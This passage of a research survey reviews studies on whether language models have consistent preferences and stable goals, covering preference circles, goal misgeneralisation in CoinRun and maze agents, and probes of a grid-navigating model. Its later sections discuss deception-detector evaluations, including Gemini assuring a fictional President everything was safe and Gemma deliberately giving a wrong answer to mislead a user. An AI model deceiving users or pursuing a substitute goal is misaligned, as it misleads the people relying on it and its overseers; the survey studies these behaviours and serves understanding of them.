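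The researchers then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder 20 times, with half of the trials in each order. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over a given statement. A curve is strictly monotone if it never falls from one step to the next. The table gives the share of curves that were strictly monotone and the share that had a statistically reliable trend across the seven steps.

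| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
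| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Misunderstanding the ladders can't fully explain the models' failures. When GPT-5.4 Standard compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99 per cent of the time, even without reasoning. Yet in more than half of its curves, it was less likely to choose some step than the worse one below it.

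One stray answer out of 20 can make a curve fail the strict test. If the six steps up were independent, a pass rate of 41.3 per cent would mean that each step held about 86 per cent of the time. For Mini with reasoning on, each step would hold about 95 per cent of the time. These models' curves mostly go in the right direction, with occasional reversals.

The softer measures support this reading. On average across the 16 model configurations, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. A step's position also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. Given one choice for the ladder and one for the other statement, their fitted formula gave the ladder a higher probability in the first case 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with only 66.4 per cent when the step numbers were shuffled.

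The test is also lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. The model that always picks the first option would choose the ladder statement in exactly half of the trials at every step, so it would score 100 per cent despite having no preferences. A flat curve can also be sensible. A model that would rather see a war end than own any generator should choose peace every time, whether the generator is poor or excellent. Sensible flat curves probably explain why Claude Opus 4.6 has both the highest strict score in the table and the fewest reliable trends. Its curves were notably flat, but it ranked the steps correctly when it compared them directly.

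The effect of reasoning needs the same caution. Reasoning raised the strict score for five of the six models but lowered the share of reliable trends for all six. Models that reason may make fewer reversals, or they may favor one side more strongly, so that their curves can vary less. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Counting the flat curves with and without reasoning would help.

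The ladder results are consistent with the low rate of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because neighbouring steps differ only a little and models make more mistakes when options are close. Together, the two experiments suggest that large models rank very different outcomes consistently but often get small differences wrong when they compare the options with something unrelated.

### Several rankings in one model

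A model that reverses its preferences could have one ranking and make random errors, or it could have several rankings and use different ones on different runs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to find out which in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open models 50 items of each of four kinds and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which American city had more people, which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life, and which person should die if a self-driving car had to sacrifice one. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the letters that labelled them.

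Chawla and colleagues' test uses a property of any single ranking in which every item is equally noisy. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A and C are at least as far apart as either of the other pairs. They measured how far real choices fell short of this, and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 sets of choices simulated from the best-fitting single ranking. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was too large to be chance. It also persisted when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts hadn't caused it.

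For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it would also sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The size of the shortfall varies widely. It averaged only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, though it was statistically reliable, and about 0.09 for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

A model can fail the test and still have the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because theirs lets some items' utilities vary more than others'. If we add a mystery parcel to the earlier example, with an average utility of 0 and a spread of 3, the model picks the pay rise over the parrot 92 per cent of the time and the parrot over the parcel 63 per cent of the time, but the pay rise over the parcel only 74 per cent of the time. These choices fail the test, although one fixed set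 of average utilities produced them all. The circle of choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because no set of average utilities can make the more likely choices form a circle.

### Counting the rankings

Several consistent rankings can easily combine into a circle. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time:

- A, then B, then C
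- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A language model can act like a group whose members each have consistent preferences, and still pick A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. This is an old puzzle about voting. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament. The committee with vetoes that Wentworth described also has consistent members, but all of them take part in each decision.

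Their model of the choices gives ranking k a weight π_k and each item i a score θ_ik within that ranking. It also allows a share α_k of choices to be coin tosses:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k × [ α_k ÷ 2 + (1 − α_k) × e^θ_ik ÷ (e^θ_ik + e^θ_jk) ].

The effective number of rankings takes their weights into account. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, but two with weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as only 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks a result where the fitting procedure didn't converge properly.

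| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

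The procedure allowed at most five rankings, and it was less reliable on simulated data when the true number was five, so figures near 5 are best read as "many". The formula generally predicted held-out choices at least as well with several rankings as with one, and using several helped most with the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

In eight of the 28 cases, one ranking was enough. But the statistical test found unexplained inconsistency in such cases too, so the mixture can't fully explain the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues mention, but don't pursue, another possibility, that a model's choices depend on different features in different comparisons. It might compare the athlete with the executive by wealth, the executive with the old woman by age, and the old woman with the athlete by something else. That would produce a stable circle of preferences without several rankings of everyone.

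### Circles about facts

The city populations and half-lives matter for what the experiment shows about preferences, because whether Denver is larger than Detroit is a question of fact. A model that knew the correct ranking would never choose in a circle. Yet DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings of the cities. In two of them, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, Denver is the third-largest city on the list, almost level with New York. In the main ranking it is 41st, and in reality it is the 19th-largest city in the country.

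Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and distinguish it from the conflicting values they see in the moral dilemmas. Counting rankings can't separate the two, since OLMo 3 has twice as many rankings for city populations as for deciding whom to sacrifice. If mistakes about facts can produce circles and multiple rankings, finding the same pattern in moral choices isn't enough to show that the model has conflicting values, because it may just as well be confused about what the question is asking.

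A single ranking isn't enough to show that a model has values. Gemma 4 has a single ranking of cities by population and a single ranking of people by whom to sacrifice. Both are equally consistent, so calling the second a preference requires a further reason. The content of the ranking provides a little evidence. Gemma 4 spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, which looks like a recognisable moral outlook. One of Gemma 3's two main rankings doesn't look like one, because it favours sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a pushchair.

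Chawla and colleagues say that models choose as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism. They suggest looking for the rankings in a model's written reasoning or its internal activity, which would also help distinguish values from confusion.

### Stable order, unstable distances

Choices about money are simpler to interpret, because the researcher knows what each option is worth. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first. For the open models, the researchers could also read the scores that determine the answer, which showed how strongly a model preferred one option to the other.

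The models' preferences were almost perfectly transitive, and the models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. These are the most consistent results in any of these studies, but the task was also the easiest. A model can rank any number of portfolios without contradicting itself by subtracting some multiple of the risk from the return, whereas no such formula is available for comparing things as different as a parrot and a property law.

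The strength of the models' preferences was less stable. Moving a portfolio to a different position changed how much they favoured it, as did adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Adding a third chemical similarly changed which of two others the roundworms preferred. The shifts in the models' preferences seldom changed which portfolio a model chose, unless the model was nearly indifferent.

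This matters for expected utility because choices under risk depend on the distances between utilities as well as their ranking, as the umbrella example showed. If those distances change with the order in which the options are presented, an agent may have a consistent ranking but no stable utility function.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested distances directly by asking models for dollar amounts. Each model read a description of what a traveller or tenant wanted, then estimated the most that person would pay for an item. Given two items with their prices, it also estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to find them equally good.

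Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. These estimates imply that the person would prefer the second room until it cost $60 more than the first. If the model gives $25 when asked directly for that difference, no pair of values for the two rooms fits all three estimates.

The researchers asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each of 300 questions 15 times. They averaged the answers, so random variation had little effect on the results. They then found the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's average answers. The typical remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels.

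The hotel figures may look worse than the flight figures partly because of the study's design. For each traveller, the researchers fitted 38 answers about flights with 19 adjustable values, but 23 answers about hotels with only three. More adjustable values can make inconsistent answers fit better. Comparing answers to the two kinds of question is sounder. These answers differed reliably for 42 to 88 per cent of the pairs tested, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite items in one to six of the 48 pairs.

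A low rate of reliable differences isn't always a good sign. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate but also the worst fit for hotels. Its answers may have varied so much that the test couldn't detect the disagreement.

The model was estimating what somebody else wants, so these results are weak evidence about any preferences of its own. They matter more to someone whose AI agent books hotels, because the agent may pick a different room depending on whether its designer had it value the rooms separately or compare them in pairs. Ford and colleagues also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price. This may be false for a traveller on a tight budget, but that is unlikely to explain errors of several per cent on a flight.

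### When models may answer "it depends"

Most of these experiments force a model to choose, but *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it doesn't have to. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They also gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which these kinds of values conflict, and worked out a second ranking from its answers about what it would do. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

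When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, how well the two rankings agreed varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the rankings agree much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation near zero or below for many models.

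The same models can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the experimenter allows. The first change helps because Mahajan and colleagues discard the neutral answers, which removes comparisons where the model had little basis for choosing. The second leaves too few choices for a reliable ranking. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral about 90 per cent of them, only 12 comparisons remain to rank all 16 values. The resulting low correlations mostly reflect missing data, and don't show that models act against what they say.

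When the models compared the values in the abstract, at least 48 per cent of each model's answers were neutral, and some models answered neutrally every time. This doesn't prove that their preferences are incomplete, because "depends" is a sensible reply when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. The answer may differ between a doctor and a journalist. A gap in Thornley's sense would remain even after the question specified the case and one side was slightly improved. None of these studies ran that test with neutral answers allowed.

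The standard for passing also affects the result. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model ranks seven moral principles in a single order. The lenient test requires the model to choose in line with the order at least half the time for every pair of principles, and the strict test requires at least 90 per cent. A model that calls lying worse than breaking a promise in seven answers out of ten could pass the lenient test but would fail the strict one.

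### The effects of size and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences grew steadily more consistent with scale in models from early 2025 and before. Size matters much less among newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted utilities predicted 93.6 per cent of the choices of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and between 93.4 and 95.6 per cent for the other six. On the ladders, GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger Standard version whether reasoning was on or off, and Ministral-3B, a tiny model by current standards, did as well without reasoning as GPT-5.4 Standard did with it.

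Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than its teacher. They haven't tested this.

Comparing older models with newer and larger ones from the same family gives no clear pattern either. Gemma 4 31B has fewer rankings than Gemma 3 12B for the car dilemmas and more for the jokes. Qwen 3.6 35B is much more consistent than Qwen 2.5 14B about city populations, but no more consistent about whom to sacrifice. Mahajan and colleagues did find that the two rankings agreed more closely in more capable models, but only in one of the three versions of their experiment, and with only 16 models.

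The most likely explanation is that capability removes the crude inconsistencies first. A model that can't follow the question, or can't tell which of two portfolios is obviously better, will contradict itself constantly. Once models can do these things, further capability does little to make them choose consistently between close options or give the same answer when a question is reworded. The view that selection makes systems coherent predicts this order, since crude inconsistencies do the most harm. But it also predicts that the remaining inconsistencies should do little harm, and a disagreement worth a fifth of the price of a hotel room matters to the guest.

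Reasoning has a larger effect than size in the GPT-5.4 family, but the other three models in the table changed by less than ten points, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid got worse. Buchanan and Foster's models show that reasoning isn't necessary for consistency on simple tasks, and it doesn't guarantee consistency on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but had the most rankings of any model on the car dilemmas.

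Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out an order that a model's preferences already have. They point out that reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least coherent, such as religion and personal freedom. This is weak evidence, because only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom. By contrast, among the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the least coherent model gained most from reasoning.

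### How people compare

People contradict themselves too, so a model that isn't perfectly consistent might still be as consistent as a person. The experiments here can't show whether this is so, because their human answers came from a large crowd. Chawla and colleagues applied their method to those answers to the car dilemmas and got an effective number of 2.57 rankings, which is lower than the figure for four of the seven models. The main human ranking, with 59 per cent of the weight, protects the vulnerable, while another with 26 per cent protects doctors and executives. These rankings could easily come from different people, each with one consistent ranking, whereas a model's rankings all belong to the same model.

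Ford and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite research on individuals. People's circular choices mostly involve options that they value almost equally, which resembles the pattern in language models. Once researchers allow for random slips, serious violations of transitivity are rare in people. Random slips around a single ranking didn't explain the models' circular choices, so people may be more consistent than some models. People's answers about what they would pay also change with the wording of the question. Ford and colleagues propose asking people and models the same questions about flights and hotels, which would be the first fair comparison.

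Larger models may be acquiring one human inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As people tend to, GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. This curve fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

Suppose an agent values a delayed sum at amount ÷ (1 + 0.2 × months). It prefers $1,000 today to $1,150 next month, which it values at only about $958. But it prefers $1,150 in 13 months, which it values at about $319, to $1,000 in 12 months, which it values at about $294. It will therefore pay a dollar today to swap the $1,000 due in 12 months for the $1,150 due in 13, and a year from now it will pay another dollar to swap back. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they didn't test whether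 the models would reverse their choice.

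## Whether an ascribed goal predicts behaviour in new situations

A model that ranks outcomes consistently can still surprise people who inferred the wrong goal from its past behaviour. Several goals usually fit that behaviour, and they lead to different actions only after a distribution shift.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the system may learn to predict either which code is correct or which code an engineer will call correct. Both policies get full marks in training. But if someone writes faulty code that fools the engineer, the first will reject it and the second will approve it.

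*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risky kind of shift between training and deployment using the share of distinguishing situations in each. A situation is distinguishing if the developers' goal and some substitute for it require clearly different behaviour. The share of these situations is α in training and β after deployment. When α is close to 0, training hardly ever penalises the substitute, and if β is close to 1, a system that has learned the substitute will go wrong in almost every situation after deployment.

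### The coin that moved

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned any reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

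Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent was rewarded for getting the coin throughout training.

They also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and one that led efficiently to its new position each had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent. A path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of only 7 per cent. A system can therefore look very much like an agent to an observer who is wrong about its goal.

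The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits the substitute goal "go right", but it also fits "reach the wall". To test which goal better predicted its behaviour, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. However, the agent's network also includes a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from them would have expected it to stop there.

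More varied training helps a lot. Placing coins randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to find them anywhere.

A follow-up called *CoinRun* (2023) shows why a success rate needs a baseline. A standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident, so the standard agent's success rate doesn't show that it had even partly learned the right goal.

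Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or come up more often. In one experiment they trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not required it to favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the way such networks learn.

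### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

An observer who has correctly identified a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for systems that act on a model of the world. They assume that the system always picks the action it believes is best and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

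Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for one of those two types and treatment B works for both. Doctors now want to use the AI on patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how either treatment affects the other three types in that condition, so the AI could believe various things about them:

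| What the AI believes about the other three types | A works for | B works for | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will work for none of them and B for two | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| A will work for all of them and B for none | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs doesn't help us choose between them, because the AI's experience hasn't given it a way to learn the truth.

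Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when prediction is possible. In a case like this one, an observer can rule out treatment A only if B's lead among the patients seen in the new condition is larger than the share of patients never seen in it. Here B leads by one patient in five and three in five are unseen, so the observer can't rule out A. If nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, the same lead would be enough, because only one in ten would be unseen. Past behaviour is therefore a fairly good guide to a new situation only when most of the cases in it are familiar.

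### What has to be added to the stance

Shah raised a related objection to using Dennett's account to forecast danger, in a reply to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay that applies the account to AI safety. In these forecasts, a system does something after deployment that it has never done before, and this could lead to human extinction. People usually explain the new behaviour by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent just means that the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the evidence that the system is an agent comes from situations in which nobody's survival was at stake. Shah asks why the stance's predictions should still be reliable in a situation where the prediction is that everyone dies.

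He concludes that a forecast needs some other support, which could come from details of how the system works, extrapolation of measured trends, or analysis of the kinds of policy that training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that an intentional description doesn't have to be a summary of the past, since we can require it to predict behaviour in new situations too. A description that does this well will have to match the real causes of the behaviour, so whoever writes it will need assumptions about the system's design and training. But on this view the assumptions explain why an intentional description works, and they don't replace it as an account of what an agent is. jbkjr accepted that the stance alone can't make the case for danger, and Shah agreed with the whole reply.

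They have little left to disagree about, and in practice an ascribed goal still needs the extra support Shah asked for before it is used to predict behaviour in new situations. CoinRun shows what that support can look like. "It wants the coin" correctly predicted the agent's route through a huge number of levels, but the coin had never moved during training, and knowing this was the useful warning. Trends are probably the weakest of Shah's three supports in such a case, because the agent's success at getting the coin was also a very steady trend.

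### A language model in a grid world

Details of how a system works can help only if researchers can find them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues looked for them in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like, and the researchers could calculate the best moves from every square.

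The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" therefore predicted the model's behaviour about as well after these changes as before, though this is an easy test of generalisation.

It did less well when the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in an agent that earned rewards for opening chests. Chests had outnumbered keys in its training, and when keys were plentiful it collected all of them, though it needed only half.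 That agent had learned to value keys in the same game, whereas the language model may have learned the association from the many games in which finding a key means progress.

Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers (probes) to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. It was imprecise about walls but usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. This gave the researchers a rough copy of the map the model seemed to be using, so they could check whether a move that was wrong on the real grid made sense on that map.

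| Grids | Best moves on the real grid | Best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| No walls | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Most maze-like | 66.6% | 65.8% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

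This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. About 87 per cent of the moves were among the best on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the map decoded from its activity. Some wrong moves would also match the decoded map by chance, because in an open area two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, they got a better fit than with the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

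Before the model wrote out its reasoning, probes could read about 75 per cent of the map from its activity, but afterwards they could read only about 60 per cent. The probe's accuracy in identifying the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Plans of five moves or more were easier to read before the reasoning, though even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model may lose information about the rest of the map as it chooses a move, or it may store that information in a form the probe can't read.

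The researchers also ran something close to List's test of whether a goal makes a difference to behaviour. They replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points the probes had read had no effect. The probes therefore found information that correlates with the model's choices, but nobody has shown that the model uses the information in those places to choose.

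A setting this small is good for distinguishing a missing goal from a mistaken belief, because the researchers know the best move at every step. It is much less informative about lasting goals, since the prompt supplies the goal and the model sees the whole grid. When the researchers hid part of the grid, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers left the partly hidden version for later work.

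### Whose goal is it?

Whether the goal belongs to the network or to the "agent" that the prompt describes matters a great deal in a conversation, though it hardly matters in a grid. The wants that appear in a model's dialogue may be those of a character it is playing, according to the role-play view that Shanahan and others defend. If the model has instructions, tools and a file of notes, the goal could also belong to the whole system that the model forms with them.

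Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into this problem because they needed clear examples of models deceiving people. In one existing test, the model is told that it is a secret agent guarding documents, that there has been a security breach, and that the President is asking whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been writing a scene, in which case the intent to deceive was the character's, not the model's. When asked to stop role-playing after tests of this kind, the model almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

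Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. The researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, although strong evidence against it sometimes worked. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie. Whether an observer should say that a model has a new belief or is only acting can therefore depend on a few words in the prompt.

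We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because its desires are easy to guess. With a language model, we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. In ordinary conversation the model also only talks, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. An agent that edits files or spends money takes actions that we can compare with its words.

Smith and colleagues agree with Dennett about what a belief is. Dennett's approach also suggests choosing among the three candidates by the range of situations the prediction has to cover. The guard's desire for secrecy predicts the next line of the scene but is no use once the user ends the game. A goal that belongs to the network should show up whichever character it plays, while one that belongs to the arrangement should persist when the network is replaced. If a shopping agent keeps favouring one supplier after its owner replaces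 the language model inside it, the cause is probably in the instructions or the notes.

The choice also affects what counts as a failed prediction. In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question, told it that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter. Someone who thought it wanted to deceive the user would expect it to stop there, but it went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably conflicted between refusing the request and obeying the format instruction, but they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and lacked the self-control to hide this.

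### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

It is much easier to find a motive for past behaviour than to predict new behaviour from one. In its August 2026 review of an incident involving AI agents, METR explained the agents' conduct by their apparent motive. Such an explanation may well be correct, but it still needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

Smith and colleagues illustrate such a test with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of the same kind.

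Some researchers have recorded their predictions in advance. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Before the project began, Alex Turner, one of the researchers, guessed that cheese that looked closer would attract the mouse more, even when the walk was equally long, and proposed testing this. An agent that cared only about getting its reward quickly would ignore how close the cheese looked. The results supported his guess.

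The researchers also expected that a mouse choosing between the two routes would be less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, because that would be less like the situations in which it had found cheese before. Their analysis showed the opposite, which they said confused them, but the effect later turned out to be a statistical artefact.

They also built a formula that predicted from a few distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They fitted it to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others, where it was right 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for always predicting "cheese". That removed nearly half of the errors. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports a version with three features, which was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for the same baseline. These results show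 that the mouse's choice between its two destinations depends on its surroundings. But the researchers fitted the formula to mazes where the cheese had already moved, so its accuracy doesn't show that someone who had seen only the training mazes could have made the same predictions.

Examining the network also gave the researchers some control over the mouse. They recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in view, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was in roughly the same place, which suggests that it had largely stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing the goal of reaching it.

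*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to what Shah asked for, because it tries to predict an agent's choices in new situations from how it or similar agents were trained and behaved in familiar ones. The researchers trained agents in mazes to seek an object of a certain colour and shape, giving some agents one such goal and others two in sequence. They then put each agent in a maze with two objects and measured how far the frequency of its choices was from the predicted frequency. This comparison can show, for example, that expecting agents to follow colour is less accurate than expecting them to follow the goal they learned last.
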